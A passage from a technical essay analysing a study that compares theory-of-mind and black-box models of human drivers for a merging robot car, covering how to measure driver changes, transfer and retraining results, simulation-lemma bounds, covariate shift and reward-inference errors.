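| 0.48 | Holds speed | Wait | 48% | Wait |
| 2.0 | Yields | Merge | 99.8% | Merge |

For the noisy driver, the small change in weight barely alters the behaviour and leaves the robot's best response unchanged, while the large change alters both. Which change is "large" depends on whether the driver's choices are noisy, even though the weights are identical. The study's original driver has no such noise. Most of its responses are continuous, such as how hard to brake, so they may change smoothly with the weights. But going ahead of the robot and falling in behind it are separate options, and a small change in weight could make the driver switch from one to the other.

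### Measuring size without looking at the score

If "small" means that the models still do well, the finding that models transfer better when changes are small is true by definition. Swamy and colleagues come close to this when they call the nonisotropic-distance change "drastic enough that model-based is able to surpass ToM" (theory of mind), in a comment about models retrained on each changed driver. They infer the size of the change from the result that the size is supposed to explain.

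They also judge size by behaviour, which is less circular, but they don't report a number. Their judgement is sometimes hard to reconcile with the definitions. In the first version, they explain the good results with the obstructed-view, lane-prediction and blindspot-protective drivers partly by saying that these drivers plan with the same features and perfect information. But the blindspot-protective driver has extra terms in its cost, and the obstructed-view driver lacks perfect information by design. The explanation makes sense only if it refers to how these drivers behaved in that task.

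A straightforward remedy would be to calculate how differently two drivers act when placed in the same situations, before looking at any of the robot's scores:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert u_{\text{changed}}(s_i) - u_{\text{original}}(s_i) \right\rVert$$

The situations $s_1, \dots, s_N$ come from recorded encounters, and each $u$ is the action a driver would take in a given situation. Each $s_i$ must include the robot's plan, since the original driver responds to it. Acceleration and turning have different units, so the researcher must first put them on a common scale.

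Researchers already use similar measures for other purposes. *Graph-SND* (2026) gives a formula for the diversity of a team of agents. The formula takes the Wasserstein distance between the agents' action distributions and averages it over observations from actual runs. This distance is roughly how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For two drivers who each choose a single action with certainty, it is the difference between the two actions.

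The Jensen-Shannon distance, which *HyperMARL* (2024) recommends for both continuous and discrete actions, would work badly for these drivers. Because they never act at random, the distance between two of them would take its maximum value whenever their actions differed at all, so braking a fraction less would count the same as not braking. *RevengeBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents can reconstruct game-playing programs from their behaviour, uses graded distances for quantities such as turn rates to distinguish the right behaviour in the wrong amount from the wrong behaviour.

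The choice of situations matters as much as the choice of distance. In *RevengeBench*, the program under study always generates the states used for comparison, so a reconstruction can't score well by steering towards easy ones. With cars, both the robot and the human determine which states arise. Encounters with the original driver are available in advance, but they might never include the gap that makes a panicking driver stop. Encounters with the changed driver would include that gap if the robot creates it. Reporting $D$ for both sets, and separately for each trained robot, would be sensible because a robot that merges meets different situations from one that waits.

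Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, offer some evidence that behaviour is a better guide than parameters to the size of a change. They studied how far a wrong model of a person distorts the reward that a learner infers from that person's actions. In small grid mazes, they simulated people who were shortsighted or who underestimated how often their moves would go astray. They measured the difference in behaviour in two ways, as the largest difference over all states and all possible rewards and as the average difference over the states that the person visits. In one maze, the error in the inferred reward rose especially fast as the person's beliefs became less accurate. The average difference in behaviour also rose especially fast there, so it indicated the error better than the largest difference did.

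For a noisily rational person, Hong and colleagues also prove that the average difference grows at most in proportion to the change in how much the person discounts the future, provided other quantities stay within fixed bounds. This result covers gradual changes in myopia, but not the myopic driver's abrupt drop in horizon from five steps to one. They also show that a carefully constructed difference in behaviour can be tiny in every state and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. A small behavioural distance therefore does not guarantee safety, and whether it predicts good transfer needs to be tested.

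An average can also hide a brief but dangerous change. Suppose an encounter lasts 50 steps. One changed driver brakes 0.2 metres per second squared less than the original throughout. Another matches the original except for five steps in mid-merge, when it brakes 2 metres per second squared less. Both have an average difference of 0.2, but the second is more likely to cause a crash. Measuring the largest difference instead would reveal this, but if measured over every conceivable state, it would also count blind spots that no robot enters. The largest difference over visited states is a reasonable compromise.

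The change in the robot's best response needs a different calculation. Let $J(\pi, d)$ be the robot's total reward when it follows policy $\pi$ beside driver $d$, and let $\pi^*_d$ be the best policy for that driver. The cost of treating the changed driver $c$ as the original driver $o$ is

$$G = J(\pi^*_c, c) - J(\pi^*_o, c)$$

In the worked example, for drivers without noise, $G$ is 2 − (−20) = 22 when the weight falls to 0.48, and 0 when it rises to 2.0. $G$ is related to the measure of Rahman and colleagues, who pair each teammate with the best responses to the others and compare the rewards. It does not use the score of any trained model, so it avoids the most obvious form of the circularity. But $G$ is exactly what a robot would lose if it had learned the original driver perfectly and then met the changed one, so for that robot the claim that small changes do less harm would still be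 true by definition. The claim could be false for a robot with an imperfect black-box model, which might lose a lot even when $G$ is zero.

Scores are also hard to compare across drivers because some drivers make the task easier. A slower human leaves more room for a merge, whatever the robot predicts. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) describes the same difficulty with traffic signals, where a learned controller may do worse because the traffic pattern is unfamiliar or because there are more vehicles. Its experiments vary one while holding the other fixed. With drivers, one could subtract the robot's score from that of a robot with an exact model of the changed driver, which would remove most of the effect of task difficulty.

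*Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance* (Taschin and Tonguz, 2025) reports the kind of test that the driver study lacks. Taschin and Tonguz defined the distance between two traffic scenarios from vehicle counts alone. They then trained a controller of each type on each of 20 scenarios and ran it on all 20, which gave 400 results per type. Travel times were generally longer when the distance between the training and test scenarios was greater. This trend was more consistent for the learned controller than for a rule-based one, though some scenarios did not fit it.

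Eight changed drivers are too few for a similar test, particularly because each differs from the original in a different way. Testing each change at several sizes would give many more data points. The horizon could be four, three and two steps as well as one, and the limits could be reduced by 10% and 25% as well as by half. Hong and colleagues varied their simulated biases in this way. A threshold like the one in the worked example would then appear as a sudden drop in the robot's score between two neighbouring versions of the same driver.

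## How models trained on the original driver did with changed drivers

Swamy and colleagues tested transfer by giving the robot's planner each model trained with the original driver, having the robot drive beside a changed driver, and recording its total reward without retraining the model. In both versions of the study, they conclude that all the models transfer better when the changes are small, and that the theory-of-mind model tends to transfer better than the black-box model. But the patterns of scores behind these conclusions are quite different in the two versions. In the redesigned version, the black-box model did badly with drivers who made the robot's task easier.

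The team published the scores as bar charts without printing the values, so no driver's exact score is available. The axis labels and the team's comments show the direction of most results, but only their rough size.

### Transfer when the robot starts behind the human

The first version compared the theory-of-mind model with the on-policy black-box model on seven changed drivers. Drastic changes lowered both models' scores, but the theory-of-mind model still scored higher with all seven drivers. Swamy and colleagues add that this was true even with drivers for whom a retrained black-box model would have done far better.

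The paper does not discuss the seven drivers individually, but the layout of the task suggests which changes were mild. When the robot approaches from behind in the same lane, the obstructed-view, lane-prediction and blindspot-protective drivers behave almost exactly like the original. The bounded-controls driver is slow to move aside, and the panicking driver stops in front of the robot. Either behavior would reduce the reward even for a robot that predicted the human perfectly, because it would have to leave its lane or spend longer close to the other car. A lower score with these two drivers therefore does not by itself show that a model transferred badly.

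The sizes of the differences are also hard to interpret. The chart's vertical axis runs only from 20,500 to 21,000, so the largest gap it can show is less than 2.5% of the total score. That percentage means little because a reward has no natural zero. If the designers had added 100 points to every step of a 200-step drive, every score would have gone up by 20,000 and the robot would have driven the same way. To judge whether 100 points is a lot, one would need to know how many points the robot loses for a collision, and Swamy and colleagues don't give the reward's weights.

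"Transfers better" is also ambiguous, because it could mean scoring higher with a changed driver or losing less when the driver changes. Theory of mind already had the higher score with the original driver, so it could lose more and still stay ahead. For example, if one model falls from 100 to 90 and another from 95 to 88, the first still scores higher but has lost 10 points, while the second has lost 7. The team's chart has lines showing the scores with the original driver, so readers can compare the losses by eye. In the text, the team reports only that theory of mind scored higher with every changed driver and was "consistently more transferable".

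### Transfer when the robot starts ahead of the human

The redesigned version used eight drivers and the black-box model trained on idealised data, the only black-box model that had learned to merge in front of the human. This should be the fairer comparison, because with enough data that model had matched the theory-of-mind model when driving with the original driver. But neither version reports how much data the transferred models were trained on. The amount matters because, at 2,000 samples, the black-box robot still waited for the human to pass.

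| Changed driver | Theory-of-mind model | Black-box model |
|---|---|---|
| Blindspot-protective, lane-prediction | Kept its original performance | Kept its original performance |
| Myopic, bounded-controls, panicking | Scored higher than with the original driver | Did badly |
| Aggressive, obstructed-view | Did better than the black-box model | Did worse than theory of mind |
| Nonisotropic-distance | Not discussed | Not discussed |

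The changes can be partly ranked by how much they harmed the black-box model. The clearest harm came from the three drivers who go more slowly in this task (myopic, bounded-controls and panicking). The aggressive and obstructed-view drivers probably come next, but Swamy and colleagues say only that theory of mind handled them better, which doesn't show how much the black-box model's performance fell. The blindspot-protective and lane-prediction drivers did no noticeable harm. The nonisotropic-distance driver can't be ranked because the team plotted its result without commenting on it.

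The clearest failures came with drivers who were merely slow, even though the team had designed the aggressive driver to create danger. The blindspot-protective driver has a preference that the original driver lacks, but this made no difference to the models' performance. The bounded-controls driver differs from the original only in two limits.

The ranking also depends on the task, because a slow driver gets in the robot's way in the first task but leaves it more room in the second.

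The raw scores after the redesign don't fit the conclusion that all models transfer better when changes are small. If the changes that slow the driver count as large, the theory-of-mind model did better after a large change than after none. If they count as small, the black-box model did badly after a small change. The conclusion could still be right about how well each model coped with a driver, but raw scores also depend on how hard the driver made the task.

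### An easier merge and a lower score

When the human is slow, the gap in the left lane stays open longer, so the robot can merge with less help from the human. Theory of mind scored higher for this reason. Swamy and colleagues explain that its predictions still led the robot to merge, although the human no longer behaved like the original driver. They attribute the black-box model's failure to inputs unlike its training data, which led to poor predictions and then poor driving.

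To separate the two effects, let $J(\pi, d)$ be the total reward of a robot with policy $\pi$ beside driver $d$, as before, and let $\pi^*_d$ be the best policy for that driver. (A predictor combined with a planner also amounts to a policy.) The robot's shortfall is the reward it misses:

$$L(\pi, d) = J(\pi^*_d, d) - J(\pi, d)$$

When the original driver $o$ gives way to a changed driver $c$, the change in the robot's score is

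$$J(\pi, c) - J(\pi, o) = \big[J(\pi^*_c, c) - J(\pi^*_o, o)\big] - \big[L(\pi, c) - L(\pi, o)\big]$$

The first bracket is the change in what the best possible robot could earn, and the second is the change in how far this robot falls short of it. Some made-up scores show how the two can pull in opposite directions:

| | Original driver | Slower driver | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible score | 60 | 75 | +15 |
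| Theory-of-mind score | 58 | 69 | +11 |
| Theory-of-mind shortfall | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Black-box score | 58 | 40 | −18 |
| Black-box shortfall | 2 | 35 | +33 |

In this example, the easier task raises the best possible score. The black-box robot's score falls by 18 points, but its shortfall from the best possible score grows by 33, so the drop in score understates the damage by almost half. The theory-of-mind robot gains 11 points but ends up further from the best possible score than before. A higher score with slower drivers therefore doesn't prove that theory of mind predicted them well.

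The published results show that the black-box robot's failure with the three slow drivers came from its model, or from the model and planner together, and not from the task. The theory-of-mind robot scored higher with a slow driver than it had with the original driver, so a score at least that high was possible. In the first version, we can't tell how much of each drop came from the task.

Comparing two robots beside the same driver avoids most of this problem, because the best possible score cancels:

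$$J(\pi_1, c) - J(\pi_2, c) = L(\pi_2, c) - L(\pi_1, c)$$

The evidence that theory of mind did better than the black-box model with a given driver is therefore stronger than the evidence for any claim about how much worse either model did when the driver changed.

Swamy and colleagues don't describe what the black-box robot did beside the slow drivers. I can only guess that it waited.

Waiting for the human to pass would be consistent with the robot's low scores, because a slow human takes longer to get past. A human who has to gain 20 metres on the robot needs 4 seconds when driving 5 metres per second faster, and 10 seconds when driving 2 metres per second faster. During that time the robot is closing on the trucks or braking behind them. Letting the human go first would then lower the robot's score most with slow drivers, who leave it the most room to go ahead.

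Research on cooperation between artificial agents has the same measurement problem. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object that average scores ignore how capable each test partner is. Using a cooperative cooking game and a football simulator, they train an approximate best response to every partner and measure how close the tested agent comes to it. Their method would need some adapting for the merge, because they train the best responses with Proximal Policy Optimization, which never learned to merge well. A robot with an exact model of the changed driver would be a more practical reference, and Swamy and colleagues already ran one to collect data for their retraining experiments. But its planning horizon is short, so it would not always reach the best possible score either.

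### Did the changed drivers call for different driving?

Merging ahead was a good choice with at least five of the eight drivers in the redesigned test. It earned a high reward with the three slow drivers, and the blindspot-protective and lane-prediction drivers were similar enough to the original that both models kept their performance. A robot that had no predictor and always merged ahead might therefore have appeared to transfer well. The team had replaced the first task because of a more severe form of this weakness.

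Theory of mind's advantage is still real. Its robot merged because the model predicts that people avoid collisions, a sensible assumption about most drivers. But the test gives little evidence about what happens when that assumption fails. None of the eight drivers simply cares less about a collision and holds speed, as the changed driver does in the made-up merge. With that driver, a robot does better to wait than to rely on the old weight. Of the eight, the aggressive driver comes closest, and theory of mind did better there too, but a result from one driver is limited evidence.

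Wang and colleagues offer a way to choose a more demanding set of drivers. They generate many candidate partners by drawing reward weights at random, and then select a group whose best responses differ as much as possible. Their measure of variety is the determinant of a matrix $K$, in which $K_{ij}$ is the similarity between the best responses to partners $i$ and $j$. Suppose we describe merging ahead as $(1, 0)$ and waiting as $(0, 1)$, and take the dot product as the similarity. For two drivers who both call for merging, and then for one who calls for merging and one who calls for waiting, the determinants are

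$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = 0, \qquad \det\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1$$

By this measure, adding a second driver who requires the same manoeuvre from the robot adds nothing to the test, no matter how differently that driver behaves. A real application would need more detailed descriptions of what the robot does, such as when it merges and how hard it accelerates.

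### Limits of the transfer test

Each version used a single task, and the effect of slowness reversed between versions, which shows how much the results can depend on the task. The black-box model was always the same kind of small network, trained with one driver. A larger network, or one trained with several drivers, might have done better with a slow human, so the results may not hold for black-box models in general. The team made every change by hand and at one size, and no real people took part.

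Swamy and colleagues report total reward in the transfer test but not collisions or near misses. A robot could get a higher reward by making faster progress, even if it passed closer to the human. This is a particular concern with the obstructed-view driver, who may not see the robot coming.

Neither version tested how the model-free policy transfers to changed drivers. It may not behave like the black-box model, since it has no separate predictor whose forecasts could go wrong.

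More recently, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) tested model-free policies with other drivers, though not in the same merge, in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*. They built several models of human drivers from recordings of German motorways. They trained robot policies by trial and error among simulated cars that followed one model at a time, then tested the policies among cars whose models they had fitted to separate recordings. They also ran a similar experiment in which a person hands an object to a robot. Even when the researchers knew how the humans in the test would behave, training with a different kind of human could produce a better policy than training with the matching kind.

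This comparison kept the test humans fixed and varied the training, so a change in the task's difficulty cannot explain the result. The result suggests that a mismatch between training and test drivers does not necessarily hurt a model-free policy. However, Jiang and colleagues did not compare their policies with a theory-of-mind planner, so their experiment cannot show where a model-free policy would have ranked in the driver study.

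## Why small changes do less harm, and why black-box models suffer more

If two drivers act alike at nearly every moment, a robot that keeps the same policy will drive nearly the same way beside either of them and earn nearly the same reward. This follows from probability theory and holds for any policy, including a model-free one. It explains why small changes in the driver are fairly safe, but not why the black-box model performed worse than the theory-of-mind model with the same changed drivers. That difference depends on how each model predicts from unfamiliar inputs.

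### A limit on the harm from a small change

*Total variation distance* measures how differently two drivers act in a given state. It is the largest difference, over all sets of actions, between the two drivers' probabilities of choosing an action from the set. If one driver brakes with probability 0.52 and the other with probability 0.48, and both otherwise hold speed, the distance is 0.04.

Suppose the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, where the state includes everything that the drivers and the robot respond to, such as the robot's plan and the last few seconds of driving. Suppose also that the robot's reward at each step depends on the state and lies between 0 and 1. Now run the robot beside each driver from the same starting state, and match up the drivers' random choices so that they agree as often as possible. While the two runs are in the same state, the drivers act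 differently with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step. After $t$ steps, the runs have separated with probability at most $t\varepsilon$, so the expected rewards at that step differ by at most $t\varepsilon$. Adding up the steps from 0 to $T-1$ gives

$$\big|J(\pi, c) - J(\pi, o)\big| \le \varepsilon\,(0 + 1 + \dots + (T-1)) = \frac{\varepsilon\, T(T-1)}{2}$$

where $J(\pi, d)$ is again the robot's total reward with policy $\pi$ beside driver $d$, $o$ is the original driver and $c$ the changed one.

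Over 20 steps, the robot's total reward can change by at most $190\varepsilon$. This limit is 0.95 out of a possible 20 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.005, and 9.5 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. When $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.105, the limit exceeds 20 and is useless, since no two runs can differ by more than 20.

This is a version of the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to work out how accurately a learner must estimate its environment before it can rely on plans based on the estimate. For a robot car, the human driver is part of the environment, so the original driver corresponds to the estimate and the changed driver to the real environment. The accuracy Kearns and Singh require depends on the number of states, which is infinite when positions and speeds are continuous. Comparing whole distributions of actions,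 as above, avoids this problem.

The simple limit is also looser than it needs to be. It adds $\varepsilon$ at every step, as though runs that had already separated could separate again. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead keep track of the probability that the runs are still together, which is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ after $t$ steps. In the present notation, their limit is

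$$T - \frac{1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T}{\varepsilon}$$

| $\varepsilon$ | Simple limit over 20 steps | Sharper limit over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 11.2 |
| 0.2 | 38 (useless) | 15.1 |

Lobel and Parr prove that no better limit is possible under these assumptions, using an example that can be adapted to driving. With the original driver, the robot receives a reward of 1 at every step. The changed driver has a 5% chance of causing a crash at each step, and after a crash the robot receives nothing. The robot's expected total reward over 20 steps falls from 20 to 12.8, a loss of 7.2, which is exactly the sharper limit. The worst case is therefore a small chance of something irreversible. In most driving, the cars can recover from a slightly odd action, so the actual loss should be much smaller.

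Neither limit implies that a large change in the driver must lower the robot's reward. A driver who acts differently in every state has an $\varepsilon$ of 1, but if the robot is far ahead when the differences occur, its reward may not change. The limits apply equally to gains and losses, so they are consistent with the theory-of-mind robot's higher scores beside slow drivers.

A limit on the change in score also limits how far the robot can fall short of the best possible score. Let $B$ be either limit on the change in score, and suppose the robot has learned the best policy for the original driver. That policy loses at most $B$ when the driver changes. The best policy for the changed driver scores at most $B$ more with that driver than with the original, and with the original it can't score higher than the robot's policy. The robot therefore ends up at most $2B$ below the best possible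 score, as Lobel and Parr point out for learned models in general. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.005, the shortfall is less than 2 points out of 20.

### When the driver never acts at random

The original driver in the study always picks a single action in each situation. For two drivers like this, total variation distance has the same fault as the Jensen-Shannon distance, because it reaches its maximum value of 1 whenever their actions differ at all. Asadi, Misra and Littman prefer the Wasserstein distance for this reason in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

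For a driver without randomness, we can follow the physical gap between the two runs instead. Suppose that in any given state, the difference between the drivers' actions shifts the next state by at most $\delta$. Suppose also that any gap that already exists grows by a factor of at most $L$ per step. If $d_t$ is the gap after $t$ steps, then $d_{t+1} \le L\,d_t + \delta$. The runs start together, so

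$$d_T \le \delta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1}) = \delta\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1}$$

(or $T\delta$ if $L$ is exactly 1). Asadi and colleagues prove a more general version that allows for randomness.

| Growth factor $L$ | Largest gap after 5 steps | Largest gap after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $4.1\delta$ | $8.8\delta$ |
| 1 | $5\delta$ | $20\delta$ |
| 1.1 | $6.1\delta$ | $57\delta$ |

The growth factor matters more as the drive gets longer. It is below 1 when the cars correct their deviations, as when a driver drifts slightly and steers back to the middle of the lane. It tends to be above 1 when one difference leads to another. A driver who brakes a little less ends up going faster, and the extra speed keeps widening the gap. A difference of 0.2 metres per second squared in braking moves the car by 2.5 metres in five seconds. Asadi and colleagues show that the limit needs only the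 smaller of the two environments' growth factors, so it holds if the growth factor is below 1 when driving beside either the original or the changed driver.

How much reward a gap loses depends on how steeply the reward changes with position. Suppose the drivers' different actions shift the cars by one centimetre per step, the growth factor $L$ is 1.1, and the reward changes by at most 0.1 per metre. After 20 steps the gap is at most 57 centimetres, and the total reward differs by at most 0.37 out of 20. This calculation fails if a penalty applies only on contact, because one centimetre can separate a near miss from a crash. It also fails if a driver is close to switching between two manoeuvres, as in the earlier threshold example, because no finite growth factor holds across the switch. Small changes are therefore reliably safe only where both the driver's choices and the robot's reward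 vary smoothly.

### Unfamiliar inputs at every step

These limits apply equally to a planner with a black-box model and a planner with a theory-of-mind model, so the gap between the two must come from how each model makes its forecasts.

Let $z$ be a set of inputs from the training data and $z'$ a set that the robot meets beside the changed driver, at a distance $d$ from $z$. The network forecasts $g(z')$, while the original driver would do $h_o(z')$ and the changed driver does $h_c(z')$. Going from the forecast to the truth in stages gives

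$$\big|g(z') - h_c(z')\big| \le e + (K_g + K_o)\,d + \delta$$

Here $e$ is the network's error on the training inputs $z$, and $\delta$ is the difference between the two drivers' actions. $K_g$ and $K_o$ are the most that the network's forecast and the original driver's action can change per unit of distance. A theory-of-mind model with the right features and weights computes $h_o$ exactly for any inputs, so its only error comes from $\delta$. The black-box model can also have the other errors, which grow as the inputs get farther from the training inputs.

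The network that Swamy and colleagues used takes the recent history of both cars as input. A slow driver therefore causes a lot of covariate shift, because the speeds and accelerations in that history differ from those in the training data for as long as the driver is slow. The blindspot-protective driver probably has an ordinary history except when a car is in its blind spot, which would explain why the black-box model kept its performance with that driver.

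How much error an unfamiliar history causes depends on what the network has learned to do with it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the original driver brakes at $4 - 0.2g$ metres per second squared when the robot is $g$ metres ahead, for gaps of up to 20 metres. Suppose also that the driver's speed in every recording was $v = 20 + g/2$ metres per second. A network could then fit the recordings perfectly with the rule $12 - 0.4v$, which ignores the gap. Now the robot meets a slower driver who responds to the gap in the same way, but is travelling at 15 metres per second when the gap is 20 metres. This driver doesn't brake, but the network's rule predicts braking at 6 metres per second squared. Both drivers respond identically to the gap, so $\delta$ is zero. The entire error is the network's slope of 0.4 multiplied by the difference of 15 metres per second between this driver's speed and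 the recorded speed at the same gap.

Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, give two reasons why networks pick up rules of this sort. A large network can represent many rules that fit the data equally well, including some based on accidental correlations. The usual training methods may also settle on an easy correlation before finding the real cause. In their example, a network learns to predict braking once the brake lights are on, but never learns to recognise when a driver will need to brake. More inputs mean more such correlations, so a detailed history can make a predictor less reliable even while improving its accuracy on familiar data. Swamy and colleagues suggest something similar in the first version of their study, comparing the black-box model's poor transfer to overfitting a narrow dataset.

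Asadi and colleagues propose making networks less sensitive by limiting how steeply their output can change with their input, which amounts to reducing $K_g$. To test whether unfamiliar histories were the main problem in the driving study, one could train the black-box model without the histories and repeat the transfer test. If they were, the model should do better beside slow drivers.

### How the errors compound

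Covariate shift can also result from a model's own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard result for a learner that imitates an expert. Suppose the learner chooses the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, and each step incurs a penalty between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the learner's expected total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\varepsilon$, because the learner has $T$ opportunities to make a first mistake and, in the worst case, every later step also goes wrong. This is the $\varepsilon T^2$ growth described earlier. In predicting human driving, the expert is the human and the learner is the model that forecasts one action after another.

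Ross and colleagues also quote a formula from an earlier example, in which each forecast uses the previous one as its input. With an error rate of 1% per step, the formula gives about 1.9 expected mistakes over 20 steps and 6.4 over 40. If mistakes didn't carry over, the figures would be 0.2 and 0.4.

The extra cost can grow more slowly if the learner can recover from its mistakes. Ross and colleagues prove that it is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits and $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the cost of the rest of the task. This bound grows in proportion to $T$ if $u$ stays small. Their algorithm, DAgger, uses on-policy data to get a low error rate in the states the learner visits. For the black-box model, however, such data cover only the states that the robot visits beside the original driver, so a changed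 driver can still produce unfamiliar states.

The theorem assumes that the learner starts in familiar states and leaves them only through its own mistakes. The transfer test is harsher because a changed driver can produce unfamiliar inputs from the first few steps, before the model has made any mistake. In that case, the error rate measured with the original driver guarantees very little.

Replanning limits compounding errors but not covariate shift. Because the robot makes a new forecast at each step, errors can compound only within one forecast. $T^2$ is 25 for a five-step forecast and 400 for a 20-step one. Swamy and colleagues' network also appears to output a whole plan at once, in which case little would compound within a forecast. However, each new observation of a slow driver is as unlike the training data as the last. I therefore suspect that covariate shift from the driver did more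 damage in the transfer test than compounding did.

More recent work suggests that compounding can be worse in driving than the $T^2$ result implies. That result counts a forecast as either right or wrong, but a forecast of steering or braking is nearly always slightly wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for continuous actions like these, the error of a broad class of simple imitation algorithms can grow exponentially with the length of the task, as $L^T$ does in the distance version above, and that longer demonstrations don't remove the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) infers from this that a better training procedure alone can't solve the problem. It proposes having the network output several actions at a time and collecting exploratory data. Both results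 are about worst cases, so they don't show that every driving predictor's errors grow this fast.

### Solving the driver's problem again

When the human drives at 15 metres per second, the theory-of-mind model, which doesn't use a history, solves the same optimisation from a different starting point, as it did in unfamiliar encounters with the original driver. Its designers also wrote the features themselves, which ruled out many misleading correlations in advance. A network may link braking to speed by accident, but in the theory-of-mind model the driver brakes because of how close the robot is.

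Forecasts of a changed driver are still wrong, but the errors are more limited. Suppose the original driver can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared and the bounded-controls driver at only 1.5. If both accelerate as hard as they can, a two-second forecast puts the changed driver 3 metres too far forward. The robot then observes the real position and makes a new forecast. In the merge, this error is on the safe side, because the human will be further back than forecast. If the changed driver also brakes less hard than the original, the robot could have less room than forecast, which is dangerous. Good transfer therefore depends partly on the direction of the error.

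Sun and colleagues argue generally for predictors that plan as the human would. Such a predictor may miss the details of someone's driving, but it usually still gets basics like staying on the road and avoiding collisions right. In their tests on recorded traffic, a neural network was more accurate on familiar data, but the planning-based predictor held up far better when the data changed.

### When the assumed structure is wrong

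A theory-of-mind model can also fail because its assumptions are wrong. Sun and colleagues note that designers may omit or misdescribe things people care about, for example by treating front and side collisions alike. Real people also misjudge situations and have biases that no reward describes. Both problems make $\delta$ large in the inequality above, and computing the original driver's best plan more carefully won't reduce it. The aggressive driver, who wants to be in front of the robot, is an extreme case.

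Inverse reinforcement learning infers reward weights from people's actions by assuming that they decide in a particular way, so it can also get the weights wrong if they decide differently. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a shortsighted person who walks towards a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to notice. A learner that assumes the person can see both concludes that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much as the larger one. In random decision problems and a simple car environment, wrongly assuming that people were noisily rational harmed the inferred rewards much more than differences in the type of irrationality did.

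Even a tiny difference between the assumed model and a person's actual behaviour can badly distort the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues proved this for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model of the person and any set of recorded actions. In every case, there is a possible person for whom each recorded action was the single most likely choice, yet the squared error in the inferred reward's parameters is more than half the largest possible.

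The proof depends on a contrived person, however. Hong and colleagues make the person greatly overvalue a tiny range around each recorded action and behave almost exactly as the model assumes everywhere else. The ranges are so narrow that the overall difference in behaviour is negligible, but the learner's data contain only actions inside them. In their illustration, the person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the learner's data contain a single choice of 1. The learner infers that the person prefers high numbers, but the person actually prefers low ones, except for an unusual preference for numbers extremely close to 1. Such a person would rarely produce these recordings, because the ranges are so tiny that even a greatly increased preference for them leaves them unlikely to be chosen. A large, varied set of recordings would be unlikely to mislead the learner in this way.

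Under stricter conditions, Hong and colleagues prove a reassuring result:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \big\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the person's true reward weights and $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred weights. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real person's behaviour and the model's, averaged over the states that the person visits. It is zero when the two match. The constant $c$ measures how clearly the recorded behaviour distinguishes one set of weights from another. If $D$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.5, the typical error in the weights is at most about 0.2. If $c$ is only 0.01, the error could be as large as 1.4. Recordings in which the robot never comes near the human would give a very small $c$ for the weight on car proximity, because nearly any value of that weight would fit them equally well.

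The result requires that the recordings identify a single best set of weights. It also requires, roughly, that an action that becomes less attractive as a weight rises does not become attractive again as the weight rises further. Hong and colleagues found a simple grid maze that violates this second condition, and driving might violate it too. A driver who hardly minds being close to other cars may speed up to make progress, one who minds somewhat more may brake, and one who minds very much may speed up again to get away from them.

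Their experiments suggest that the reassuring result better describes what happens in practice. Besides the grid mazes, they used a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad and the learner infers the pad's position from how the player flies. They simulated players who misjudged the thrusters or were still learning, and recorded ten real people, who tended not to allow enough for gravity. The closer the assumed model was to the real players' behaviour, the more accurately the learner inferred the pad's position, and small errors in the model never led to very large errors in the result. A landing game with one unknown is much simpler than traffic, though, where a learner has to infer several weights at once.

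The transfer test could not produce this second kind of failure. The theory-of-mind model learned its weights from the original driver, whose features and planning matched its assumptions exactly, so a changed driver could make its forecasts wrong but not its weights. A real driver would not match the assumptions as well, even during training. A theory-of-mind model trained on real people would therefore start with some error in its weights, and its advantage in transfer could be smaller than in the simulation.

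## Retraining on the changed driver, and why accurate predictions can earn less

When engineers retrain a theory-of-mind model on a changed driver, its weights can be wrong as well as its forecasts, because inverse reinforcement learning has to fit the weights to someone whose planning or preferences the model cannot fully describe. Swamy and colleagues tested both transfer and retraining and call theory of mind robust in both cases, but "robust" means something different in each. In transfer, it means that a model fitted to the original driver still earns a good reward beside a changed one, and in retraining, that a model with wrong assumptions still learns something useful from the changed driver's own data.

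Different models can do better on the two tests, even for the same driver. In the first version of the study, the theory-of-mind model transferred better to the panicking driver, but the black-box model did far better after the team retrained both.

### Retraining when the robot starts behind the human

In the first version, Swamy and colleagues retrained the theory-of-mind model and the on-policy black-box model on each of the seven changed drivers:

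| Changed driver | Result after retraining |
|---|---|
| Blindspot-protective, obstructed-view, lane-prediction | Both models nearly matched their scores with the original driver, and theory of mind stayed ahead |
| Bounded-controls | Both scored lower than with the original driver, and theory of mind stayed ahead |
| Nonisotropic-distance | The black-box model overtook after about 900 samples |
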